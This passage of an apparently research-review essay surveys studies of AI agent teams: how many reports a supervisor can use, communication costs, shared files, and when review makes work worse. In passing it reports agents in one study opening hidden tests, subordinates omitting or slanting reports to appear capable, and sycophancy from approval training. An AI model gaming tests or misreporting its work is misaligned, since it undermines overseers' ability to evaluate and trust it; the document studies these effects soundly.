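At the first step, 67.7% of choices went to one subordinate and 30.0% to another, which gives an entropy of about 1 bit. By the sixth step, three subordinates had shares of 21.6%, 20.0% and 17.6%, and the entropy could have been as high as 2.7 bits. But these shares combine many models and tasks, so choices may have spread out because different tasks needed different subordinates by then, even if each supervisor's own choice had low entropy.

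The formula's close fit is also weak evidence for it, because the formula has six adjustable values and the main analysis covers only six steps. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since its second term grows without limit while entropy can't exceed 2.8 bits. In a separate 12-step test, steps with higher entropy had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.73). Accumulating context may have caused both the higher entropy and the lower success rates, but earlier errors may have caused them instead.

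Zhu and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing the subordinates' outputs with clean, correct evidence. β fell from 0.47 to 0.16, so the context term would add about 0.2 bits over the first six steps instead of 0.6. The size of the swings, A, fell from 3.16 to 0.49. Adding errors raised A to 9.85 but reduced β to 0.32, so β doesn't simply measure how bad the reports are. Still, the quality of reports clearly affected the supervisor's uncertainty, and limiting the number of reports would not address their quality.

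More reasoning made some supervisors worse. Switching GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort cut its token use by about 69% and raised its share of successful steps from 25.1% to 30.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model's own reasoning competes with instructions and reports for its attention. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

### A stronger supervisor or stronger subordinates

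Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found that reasoning helped the supervisor a great deal. They varied the sizes of the supervisor and its three subordinates separately, using Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The subordinates searched the web, ran code and read files. With an 8-billion-parameter supervisor, the scores on 165 questions from GAIA, a test of tool use, were:

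| Size of subordinates | Supervisor reasons first | Nobody reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.0% | 7.9% |
| 8 billion | 23.0% | 12.7% |
| 32 billion | 23.6% | 13.3% |

The difference between 23.0% and 23.6% is one question. A larger supervisor, with 32 billion parameters and reasoning for every agent, didn't clearly help either, scoring between 21.2% and 23.6%.

This doesn't mean that a good supervisor can make up for any number of poor reports. Across the study's five benchmarks, reasoning cut the supervisor's average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1 per question, so the supervisor had few reports to read and the subordinates had few chances to affect the result. The subordinates' functions still mattered, since removing the web searcher cut the GAIA score from 23.0% to 13.3%.

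The supervisor also read a compact record of earlier steps instead of the whole conversation. When Żywot and colleagues removed this record, the supervisor's score on mathematics problems fell from 55.0% to 36.7%, but its score on questions that combine facts from several documents rose from 14.0% to 18.0%. The compact record may help explain why reasoning was useful here but harmful in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where supervisors read long outputs. This is a guess, because the models and tasks also differed.

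### Splitting, delegating and combining

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested ten models as supervisors on 400 problems of eight kinds. The supervisor couldn't use tools or solve the problem alone, and the software hid part of the task from it, so it relied heavily on its subordinates' results. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5.

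A language model also graded how well each supervisor split the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Combining generally got the lowest grades, and its grades dropped most on long surveys of research and on web searches whose results had to go into one table. The model's grades correlated with human grades at about 0.7 to 0.8, which is good enough for rough comparisons. The subordinates may have left out what the supervisor needed, so a low grade for combining doesn't necessarily mean that the supervisor read badly.

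Running more subordinates at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The time saved depended on whether the supervisor avoided duplicated work and unnecessary waiting.

Gao and colleagues also gave supervisors notes from earlier runs about useful methods and the strengths of each subordinate model. With these notes, GPT-5.4's score rose from 48.2 to 54.7 on long surveys and from 10.0 to 16.4 on finding the causes of software failures. Removing the notes on subordinate models hurt performance the most. A supervisor with this information can assign work better and may also choose better which reports to check.

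### How many reports a supervisor can use

None of these studies varied the number of reports while keeping the information in them the same, so they don't establish the maximum number a supervisor can handle. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that allowing more agents tended to lower scores, but adding agents also changes how the supervisor divides the work. Studies of input length don't establish a maximum either, since 64 reports in a standard format may be easier to read than one disorganised document of the same length.

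As a rough comparison, the eight reports in the running example are shorter in total than the shortest *LOCA-bench* setting. Reports from 64 workers are as long as the 32,000-token setting, where accuracy had already fallen noticeably. Eight full logs are longer than the 128,000-token setting, where accuracy was poor for every model. Reports also accumulate, so if each of the eight subordinates reports five times, the supervisor has 20,000 tokens of reports in its context, along with its instructions and its own work.

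Lost attention can lead to more rework. In the running example, with a 5% failure rate and 500,000 tokens of rework per failure, each percentage point of failure flags that the supervisor misses adds an average of 250 tokens per subordinate. Doubling a report to 1,000 tokens therefore adds 500 tokens directly, and another 500 in average rework if the extra text makes the supervisor miss two more flags in every hundred.

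Opening a log can also use more than the 20,000 tokens it contains. If having the log in context makes the supervisor miss four more of every hundred flags from the other seven subordinates, the expected extra rework is 7,000 tokens. The supervisor could avoid this by having a separate agent read the log and answer a specific question about it.

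## What experiments on AI teams show about communication

The studies in the previous section mostly tested how well one agent uses what it reads. Other studies compare whole teams whose members share information in different ways. In these experiments, the value of communication depends heavily on the task, and teams that communicate more don't reliably do better.

### Five ways to organise the same work

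*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. This made 260 combinations instead of 270, because one model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks. Every combination had the same tools and instructions and a similar reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

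| Organisation | Who communicates | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% |
| Independent | Nobody, and software joins the answers at the end | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | A supervisor with each subordinate | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | A supervisor with each subordinate, and subordinates with each other | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% |

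A turn is one round of reasoning and response, and overhead is the percentage increase in turns over a single agent. Judged by these averages, a supervisor with three subordinates took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent and solved no more tasks. But the averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team | Centralised team against single agent |
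|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% | −19.2% |
| Sequential planning | 57% | 17% | 28% | −50.3% |

The financial questions were easy to split. One subordinate could read regulatory news, another could read company filings, and a third could look at evidence about operations. The supervisor then combined what they found. A single agent had to search these sources one after another and covered less material.

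The planning task was to craft objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent could make a wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one subordinate, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third was necessary, because it could have checked the recipe and inventory itself.

The column for independent agents helps separate the value of communication from the value of running several agents. On financial analysis, independent agents achieved most of the gain, raising the score from 35% to 55% without exchanging messages, and a supervisor added another eight points. The supervisor also improved on independent agents in four of the other five tasks, even where the team did no better than one agent alone. So a supervisor can be useful once several agents are working, even if using several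 may have been a mistake. The comparison can't isolate the value of reports, because the supervisor both assigned the work and read the results.

Fixing software is the task most similar to the running example. The small drop there is weak evidence against delegating, because each model attempted only 20 of these tasks.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents help less once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less firmly. When they allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark, the term that measures this effect was no longer significant (p = 0.105). A related term remained significant, but it shows only that performance is higher on tasks where single agents also do well. The command-line tasks are another reason for caution, because a single agent solved only 34% of them and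 adding a supervisor still made results worse.

They also mixed strong and weak models on web research. The team did better when the strong model was the subordinate, scoring 21% against 19% with OpenAI's models, 42% against 37% with Anthropic's, and 23% against 18% with Google's. Żywot and colleagues, however, found that the supervisor's reasoning mattered much more than the size of its subordinates. The results may differ because subordinates in web research have to find the facts, and a supervisor can't recover what they miss. But gaps of two to five points on 100 tasks could also be chance.

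### What the overhead and error figures measure

An overhead of 285% means that the centralised team took 27.7 turns instead of 7.2, not that reports used almost three times as many tokens as the work. Multiplying turns by messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task for each of the centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. The hybrid team took 60% more turns than the centralised one without sending more messages, so overhead is a poor measure of how much agents report.

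The study also has two measures of error, which give very different impressions. Kim and colleagues put the task-level measure, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, at about 1.1 to 1.3. Even a team that failed every task would score only 1.9, because a single agent already failed 53% of them.

The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure for centralised teams to the supervisor, which checks results before combining them. The overall success rates imply that independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often, and that centralised teams failed less than 1% more often. It is also unclear what the measure captures for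 independent agents, since they never coordinate and the same study's classification of errors records no coordination failures for them.

That classification is better evidence of what a supervisor does. Agents failed to use information that had come up earlier in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and 8.3% under a supervisor. They contradicted themselves in 16.8% of cases when they worked independently and 9.1% under a supervisor. An agent reading several reports together may notice these kinds of mistakes.

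Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict success. Neither overhead (p = 0.61) nor trace-level amplification (p = 0.66) had a significant direct effect, but that doesn't prove they are harmless. The researchers assigned each kind of team one value of each measure, so there were only five values of overhead among the 260 combinations, and the model can hardly separate overhead from other differences between the teams. Still, the measures of communication added little predictive power. A simple model using the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results, and the full model explained 37.3%.

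The full model picked the best organisation for 87% of held-out combinations, but it did badly on newer AI models. On web research, it wrongly chose the hybrid team for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. With those three models, single agents solved 45%, 36% and 34% of the tasks, and centralised teams solved 48%, 44% and 48%. The older models had gained almost nothing from a supervisor on the same benchmark. A supervisor that uses current models should therefore run tests on its own tasks rather than rely on the study's percentages to estimate what it will gain or lose.

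### How many more tokens a team uses

Kim and colleagues report that single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token as centralised teams and 5.0 times as many as hybrid ones. Single agents and centralised teams had almost equal success rates, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens, which is at the low end of Anthropic's range of 3 to 10 times. This difference in token use also implies that the matched budget for reasoning left out much of what the teams read and wrote.

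Kim and colleagues also cite a higher figure of 15 times, but it comes from a 2025 Anthropic post that compared teams with ordinary chats, so it overstates the difference between a team and a single agent.

It is hard to judge a multiple in token use without knowing what the extra tokens achieved. Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had a shared forum for coordination and were told to review each other's findings. Using the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. The communicating team used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with about 310,000 for the independent agents.

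Most of that advantage disappears when the two methods are compared on the same directories. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look, and within those directories the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The team may have gained more from choosing where to search than from exchanging messages. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a developer with enough tokens could usefully run both.

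Anthropic also suggests that habits from human firms may not transfer to AI agents. People may spend a long time in meetings before they start work, but for agents "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it". This strengthens Tomašev and colleagues' argument that a supervisor should do small tasks itself.

### How messages grow with the team

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded the messages and file accesses in 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first task, each agent had part of the specification of one Python function, and the team had to combine the parts. The second task was a chain of processing steps. Each agent owned one or more consecutive steps and had to agree with its neighbours on what passed between them.

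If every agent writes to every other, the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the team's size. The teams came close to this at first. On the shared specification, teams of two agents sent an average of 6.1 messages, teams of four sent 28.5 and teams of eight sent 71.3. On the chain, messages grew as the number of agents to the power 1.92. Much of the growth came from a round of introductions early in the run. The average number of messages each agent sent to each other agent fell from about three in teams of two to 1.27 in teams of eight.

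On a longer chain with sixteen steps, the number of messages stopped growing beyond eight agents. Teams of four, eight and sixteen agents sent an average of 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages. Every agent in the largest team had a step to do, so the plateau didn't come from a shortage of work. Kim and colleagues had extrapolated from small teams that turns would keep growing as roughly n^1.7. Turns and messages are different measures, but the plateau is a reason for caution about such predictions.

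The number of messages agents sent levelled off, but the number they had to read kept growing. Teams of eight sent 34.6 individual messages and 12.3 broadcasts, while teams of sixteen sent 12.2 individual messages and 34.0 broadcasts. If every agent reads every broadcast, the total number of messages received rises from about 121 to 522, or from 15 to 33 per agent. In a team of sixteen, a broadcast takes little effort to send but takes up attention in fifteen other context windows. If sixteen subordinates each sent one report to a supervisor instead, only the supervisor would have to read the sixteen reports.

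Agents without work also sent messages. When eight agents shared a specification with only four parts, the four that held no part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. A supervisor with four subtasks should therefore use only four subordinates, even if eight are available.

These figures vary widely between runs. Destefanis and Aste ran the same settings in two batches, with identical prompts and model. On the shared specification, message counts differed significantly in 13 of 27 comparisons, and in one case the averages were 31.4 and 2.0. The chain gave agents less freedom in how to organise, and its results were almost the same in both batches. A developer who tries two reporting rules once each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the rule.

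Runs with more messages failed more often. This does not show that the messages caused the failures, because a team in trouble has more to discuss.

### When shared files save tokens

Destefanis and Aste also varied the use of shared files. Some teams could write only the finished program, some could use files as they liked, and some had to exchange all information through files.

Requiring teams to use files for the shared specification cut output tokens by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight, compared with letting teams choose whether to use them. With eight agents, it also cut the context that agents reread on each turn from about 10.5 million tokens per run to 6.6 million. Instead of explaining its part of the specification to seven others, an agent could write it down once.

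On the chain, the same requirement raised output tokens by about 17% with four agents and 10% with eight. Each step already passed its results to the next through files, so the requirement only added more files. With sixteen agents on the longer chain, the requirement raised total tokens from 333,000 to 578,000, and every run succeeded with or without it.

The eight coding subordinates would probably benefit from one shared file listing the date format and other common decisions. Requiring all communication to go through files would help them little, unless they had been sending each other the same facts repeatedly.

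### Leaders in name and interfaces without an owner

In some of these teams, one agent's instructions named it the coordinator, but no communication hub formed. With eight agents on the shared specification, none of the 1,170 channels between agents carried significantly more of an agent's messages than it would have if the agent had spread them evenly, and on the chain only 2 of 1,077 did.

Naming a coordinator didn't reliably improve success either, even when two agents had received contradictory rules. Destefanis and Aste checked this in a further 244 runs, because agents in the original runs had sometimes opened the hidden tests. In the new runs, decoy files replaced the tests. Teams that had to resolve a contradiction succeeded about 75% of the time, with or without a named coordinator.

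This is a weak test of supervision because only the coordinator knew about its role, the others did not have to report to it, and it could not reject their work. A real supervisor is set up to receive every subordinate's result.

Anthropic tried a stronger version in a larger experiment. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a forum and a shared code repository. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another also specified what kinds of teams to form, and a "CEO hierarchy" prompt put one agent in charge and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players, so the experiment may have missed a benefit of hierarchy that appears only when agents are capable of the work.

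The model made a larger difference than the prompt. In teams of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but the teams merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Anthropic averaged these results over the three prompts, so they don't show whether a CEO helped with merging.

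A supervisor may therefore see few conflicts either because its subordinates are coordinating well or because they are avoiding each other. If they are avoiding each other, problems may not appear until somebody tries to run the parts together.

Destefanis and Aste found a clear example of this problem in an eight-step program for computing invoices. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed in all ten, always at the same step. The tax agent was told to pass on its figures unrounded, and the final-invoice agent was told to round once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and could see that these instructions belonged together, but in the teams of eight the rule was split between two agents.

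More discussion didn't help. The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs and sent more messages than the four-agent teams. Each agent did its own step correctly, so either could truthfully have reported its step as finished.

Destefanis and Aste conclude that every interface between agents needs an owner. A supervisor that knows both steps can be that owner by putting the complete rule in both assignments. If this adds 40 tokens and a mismatch causes 500,000 tokens of rework, the addition is worthwhile even if it prevents only one mismatch in 12,500 projects.

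### Rewarding agents for informing others

Instructions are one way to make agents share information, and training is another. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained small Qwen3 models in teams of four with no supervisor and no assigned roles. The agents decided when to send messages and when to read them, and all four received the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token budget used).

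S is 1 if at least one agent gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its budget gets 0.875, and one that succeeds using all of it gets 0.75. Training therefore penalizes communication without banning it. For a team that usually succeeds and has used half its budget, a message that takes another 1% of the budget is worth sending if it raises the chance of success by about 0.3 percentage points.

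In one task, each agent received a private number, and one of the agents had to submit the complete list in order. Teams trained on a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for teams trained to imitate successful runs and 13% for teams whose agents were each rewarded only for their own correct list. In most teams trained on the shared reward, each agent learned to broadcast once, before reading anything from the others, which is close to the least communication that could solve the task.

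When agents were rewarded individually, they learned to wait for the others' numbers, and many eventually sent nothing. An agent's own number was useful only to its teammates, so the agent gained nothing by sending it.

This wasn't true in the second task, a maze search in which any agent could find the exit alone but benefited from knowing where the others had looked. In that task, individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones. Communication still mattered, since teams trained without messages succeeded 19 percentage points less often.

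A subordinate that learns from rewards for its own subtask may report what helps it and leave out what helps only others. For example, a coding agent trained purely to pass its own tests would have no reason to mention a new date format. An agent can leave out such information without intending to deceive, but asking for longer reports may not fix the problem. Rewarding subordinates for the success of the whole program would address the cause.

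Jha and colleagues also explain why gathering information gets harder as teams grow. If an agent needs N − 1 messages, and each reaches it and is recorded correctly in its notes with probability q, the agent has all of them with probability q^(N−1). When q is 98%, an agent that needs three messages has all of them 94% of the time, and one that needs fifteen has them all 74% of the time. A supervisor that needs one fact from each of 64 workers would have all of them only 27% of the time, unless it noticed the gaps and asked again. The trained teams did much better than the others with eight agents, but every method struggled with sixteen.

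The experiments covered only two artificial tasks, with very small models and one training run for each condition. They don't show how much today's large models have learned to share information, or whether their training has taught them not to.

### One supervisor and 999 subordinates

The Fermat team combined a supervisor, shared records and automatic checks on a much larger scale. Martin and colleagues told the supervisor to split the problem and assign the parts. They told the subordinates to expect work from it and to ask if a task was unclear. They gave no other guidance on how to organise, so these instructions did not require progress reports. Software reminded the supervisor 19 times of how much time was left.

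Besides using the shared database, each subordinate submitted its proofs to a shared repository, where a program checked them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. So the supervisor didn't have to take a subordinate's word that a proof was complete. A separate monitor reviewed every action for safety, so the supervisor didn't have to police the subordinates alone.

The first computer-checked proof of the theorem, a few months earlier, had relied on more specialised software called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes this platform of its own as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents could query it for unproved statements that were ready to work on. Dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens to complete that first proof. The later team used a third as many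 tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

That saving doesn't show that a hierarchy with a general database is more efficient than Prove2Me, because the later team also had a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate statements to prove, and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. Martin and colleagues don't compare the later team with an otherwise identical team that had no supervisor.

The earlier project shows that estimates of remaining work, a common kind of report, can mislead a supervisor. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, but another found that it depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. Both estimates were misleading, because the agents finished the entire proof, including the case of that theorem they needed, within the 11 days. On the fifth morning,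 the shared plan included an estimate of one to three weeks for the rest of another major step, which the agents completed that evening. A supervisor would have learned more from a list of finished statements than from these estimates.

The later team used roughly 2 billion output tokens, which would cost about $80,000 at Anthropic's list price for the released model, not counting the tokens the agents read. Ten 500-token reports from each subordinate would have added only 0.25% to that output, so even for a team this large, the limit on reports is the supervisor's attention rather than the cost of writing them.

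Lean made most reports unnecessary. A test suite for ordinary software is a weaker substitute for reports, because it can pass even when two parts of the program are incompatible in a way no test covers. A supervisor of coding agents therefore has to review some of the work itself or have another agent review it.

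## When a supervisor's review makes the work worse

When no program can check the work, a supervisor has to judge it and may send it back. This review takes tokens, time and attention. It can also change what subordinates produce, and sometimes it makes good work worse.

A recent experiment suggests that review can do harm even when the language models being reviewed have nothing to gain or lose. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) describes a widespread view among economists that managers should see as much as possible of what their workers do. Bengt Holmström gave this view some theoretical support in 1979, when he showed that more information about a worker never hurts if the manager uses a contract to motivate effort. Economists have since found exceptions, most of which require a worker with something to gain or lose.

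### Workers who change their behaviour when managers know more

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a manager and a worker choosing among several projects. The manager's favourite would earn the manager B. The worker's favourite would bring the worker a private benefit b, perhaps because it is easier or better for the worker's career. At first neither knows which project is which. The manager finds out with probability E and the worker with probability e, and each can raise their own probability with more effort.

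A manager who finds out picks the project worth B. Otherwise the manager accepts whatever an informed worker suggests, which earns αB on average, where α measures how well their interests match. Before subtracting the cost of the manager's own effort, the manager can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB.

The worker's effort matters only if the manager hasn't found out, so the worker adds effort until its marginal cost reaches (1 − E)b. The worker therefore does less when the manager investigates more.

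Suppose α is 0.9 and the worker's cost of effort is be²/2, so e = 1 − E. A manager who never investigates gets 0.9B, and one who always finds out gets B. A manager who finds out half the time gets only 0.725B, because the worker now puts in half the effort and the manager's investigating only partly makes up for it. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a wide span of control can help, because a busy manager leaves workers more initiative.

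The result depends on nobody knowing in advance which choice is right. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of tax evasion and embezzlement, in which both sides know what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. By this reasoning, a supervisor can safely check whether a subordinate ran the required tests, but should be more careful about second-guessing the subordinate's design choices.

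A manager's right to overrule a worker can also reduce reporting. Suppose the worker knows something that would make the manager's investigation easier, and let β be the share of b that the worker gets on average from the manager's favourite project. If the manager can overrule the worker, the worker gains from sharing the information only if β is greater than e, so a well-informed worker whose interests differ from the manager's keeps quiet. If the manager couldn't overrule the worker, sharing would always benefit the worker, provided it took no effort.

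All of this requires the subordinate to get some private benefit, b, from having its own design chosen. Without that benefit, it has no reason to do less when a supervisor might replace that design. A coding agent that handles one subtask and then stops has no obvious private benefit, although training may have given it habits with a similar effect.

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) gives a different reason for a manager to know less. When a manager can more easily learn about a worker's performance, the manager's threats can become less credible. Suppose a manager threatens to replace anyone whose project fails. If the manager can see that a worker is able but was unlucky, they will want to keep that worker. Workers who expect this have less reason to try hard. *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard* (Crémer, 2010) adds that reducing the flow of information can also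 strengthen a worker's incentive to reveal what they know.

This mechanism requires a worker who anticipates the threat and cares about it, and a manager who can't commit to carrying it out. A developer can build that commitment into software, for example by automatically reassigning any task after three failed test runs, whatever the supervisor has learned about the cause.

### Conforming to look capable

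Prat distinguishes between seeing what a worker did and seeing how it turned out. One of his examples is easy to adapt to code review. Suppose half of all files contain a flaw and half of all subordinates are able. An able subordinate always recognises a flawed file but judges a clean one correctly only half the time. The others are right half the time on both kinds of file. No subordinate knows whether it is able, and each tries to appear able to the supervisor.

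If the supervisor learns only whether each verdict was right, a subordinate does best by reporting what it found, and its verdicts are right 62.5% of the time. If the supervisor also sees the verdicts, calling every file flawed is safer, because missing a real flaw proves that a subordinate isn't able and a false alarm doesn't. So all the subordinates report a flaw in every file, their verdicts are right only half the time, and the supervisor can't tell which ones are able.

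The problem disappears if able subordinates also recognise clean files at least 75% of the time. More generally, watching actions backfires when one verdict is much better evidence of ability than the other. When the two verdicts are closer in strength as evidence, subordinates keep reporting what they find, and the supervisor learns more by watching.

Prat also finds that a manager can watch actions more safely the more reliably they see results, because only the risk of being proved wrong deters a subordinate from conforming to what the manager expects. A supervisor that can run the tests can therefore ask more freely how a subordinate made its choices.

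But Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that letting the supervisor see results can also make the work worse when some errors do more harm than others. In the running example, checking is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 4%, so a subordinate that thinks there is a 10% chance its work has failed should flag it. If it aims to be right as often as possible, though, it will report success, because success is 90% likely.

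The workers in these models care about their reputations. A subordinate could be in a similar position if its supervisor keeps notes on which models do well, or if its training rewarded answers that impressed a grader. Prat also describes a 1993 model by Canice Prendergast in which workers slant their reports towards what they think the manager already believes, because their pay depends on what they report. If their pay doesn't depend on the report, they report honestly but have little reason to investigate.

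Language models may do the same without being paid. Training on human approval can make them sycophantic, meaning they tend to go along with whoever instructs or corrects them.

### An experiment on sending work back

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested how review affects agents that face no penalty for ignoring it. Teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. A researcher gathered facts, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer wrote the report and a critic reviewed it. A supervisor passed the work from one to the next.

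In the hierarchical teams, the supervisor had loop-back authority, meaning it could reject a subordinate's work and require a revision up to twice per report. In the flat teams, the supervisor could only comment. Each kind of team wrote one report on each laptop, for a total of 86. Agachan and colleagues randomly assigned models to roles from a pool of five, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the same assignment for both reports on a laptop. All five models then scored every report from 1 to 5.

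| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Accuracy of specifications | 4.52 | 4.54 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat teams scored higher on utility (d = 0.42, p = 0.009) and clarity (d = 0.34, p = 0.030), where d is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Both gaps are only about 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and they came mainly from the flat reports' greater strategic depth and conciseness. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens but did not score significantly higher on any measure of quality. The extra 25,000 tokens per report are more than the supervisor in the running example uses to read a whole log.

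The hierarchical reports also had 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", or about five per report instead of three or four. This difference arose during revision, since the hierarchical teams' first drafts were about as long as the flat teams' reports and had about as many hedging words. In the 31 runs with a revision, the second draft had 1.95 more hedging words per 1,000 than the first. A typical revision kept 88% of the earlier draft, so the writer was mostly softening and adding to its text rather than rethinking it.

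Comparing successive drafts by the same writer provides good evidence that revision increased hedging, but weaker evidence that it reduced quality, because Agachan and colleagues compared the drafts using word counts and similar measures, not the judges' scores. Some of the hedging may also have been justified. If only two of ten customers complain about a fan's noise, "may be noisy" is more accurate than "is noisy".

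Reports scored an average of 0.14 points lower on clarity for each time the supervisor sent work back. This is a correlation, and the supervisor may have sent back the weakest work most often. Leaving out three runs in which the supervisor asked for a third revision reduces the estimate to 0.07. In the 11 runs where the supervisor sent nothing back, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than their flat counterparts, but the difference could easily be chance.

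The judges agreed poorly on scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was between 0.08 and 0.17 for the components of clarity and between 0.22 and 0.30 for the components of utility. They agreed more about which team did better. All five favoured the flat teams on utility, and that result stays significant whichever judge is left out. Four of the five favoured the flat teams on clarity, but that result is no longer significant if any one of three particular judges is left out.

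Two people also compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written which. They chose the flat report in 21 of the 39 cases where they had a preference, which is close to an even split. One preferred it in 14 of 20 cases and the other in 7 of 19. The test is too small to rule out a real difference, but it doesn't confirm the model judges' preference. The model judges may all favor qualities that people don't.

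The teams differed in more than loop-back authority, which Agachan and colleagues describe as the one link that differed between them. The hierarchical supervisor also read the whole history instead of only the latest output, had more steps available and could decide when to stop. More importantly, the flat teams' writers never revised their reports, because the process ended after the critic's review. The experiment therefore compares first drafts with drafts revised under orders, and can't show whether the orders did the harm or whether any revision would have. A third kind of team, in which the writer could choose whether to act on the critic's comments, would help to separate these explanations.

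### Other comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams

According to *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026), the field lacks evidence on whether adding governance to a capable agent improves its behaviour or only constrains it. The studies that compare flat and hierarchical teams have produced conflicting results.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, found that hierarchy usually helps. Their hierarchical teams imitate a company. Three executives plan the work, a drafter and sometimes a reviewer and a specialist carry it out, and another agent gives the final answer. In the flat teams, agents with the same roles talk as equals for up to three rounds. Scores out of 100 changed as follows from flat to hierarchical teams:

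| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0: find the answer in a passage, or say there is none | 29 → 63 | 31 → 63 | 28 → 45 |
| MuSiQue: combine facts from several paragraphs | 50 → 69 | 48 → 58 | 15 → 33 |
| MuSR: draw conclusions from a long story | 62 → 65 | 69 → 60 | 37 → 34 |

The hierarchical teams did better than the flat teams in seven of nine comparisons and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens, though still several times as many as a single agent. The flat teams were also a weak baseline on some tests. With GPT-5 mini, a single agent beat the flat team on both SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue.

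On SQuAD 2.0, the hierarchical teams said that 14% to 40% of the unanswerable questions had no answer, depending on the model and settings, while flat teams did so for at most 3%. This is an improvement, but it may not have come from review. A compliance officer checked only the format of the answer, and the flat teams had one too. A setting that restricted interaction among the agents did about as well on this test with less than half the tokens. The hierarchical teams also planned before they started, so better planning could explain some of the gain.

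*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) found that flat teams of AI agents scored an average of 5.26 percentage points higher than hierarchical teams across four tests. The study used four small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Flat teams of three, five or seven agents debated for two to four rounds and then voted. In hierarchical teams of four or seven, a leader gave instructions, read the responses and made the decision, which could go against the majority.

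The lead was statistically significant on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. It wasn't significant on tests of social situations and implicit hate speech. The size of the lead is uncertain because the reported figures are inconsistent. The table of accuracies implies an average lead of about 8 points. For social situations, it implies a lead of 9.5 points, but the statistical test gives only 0.9.

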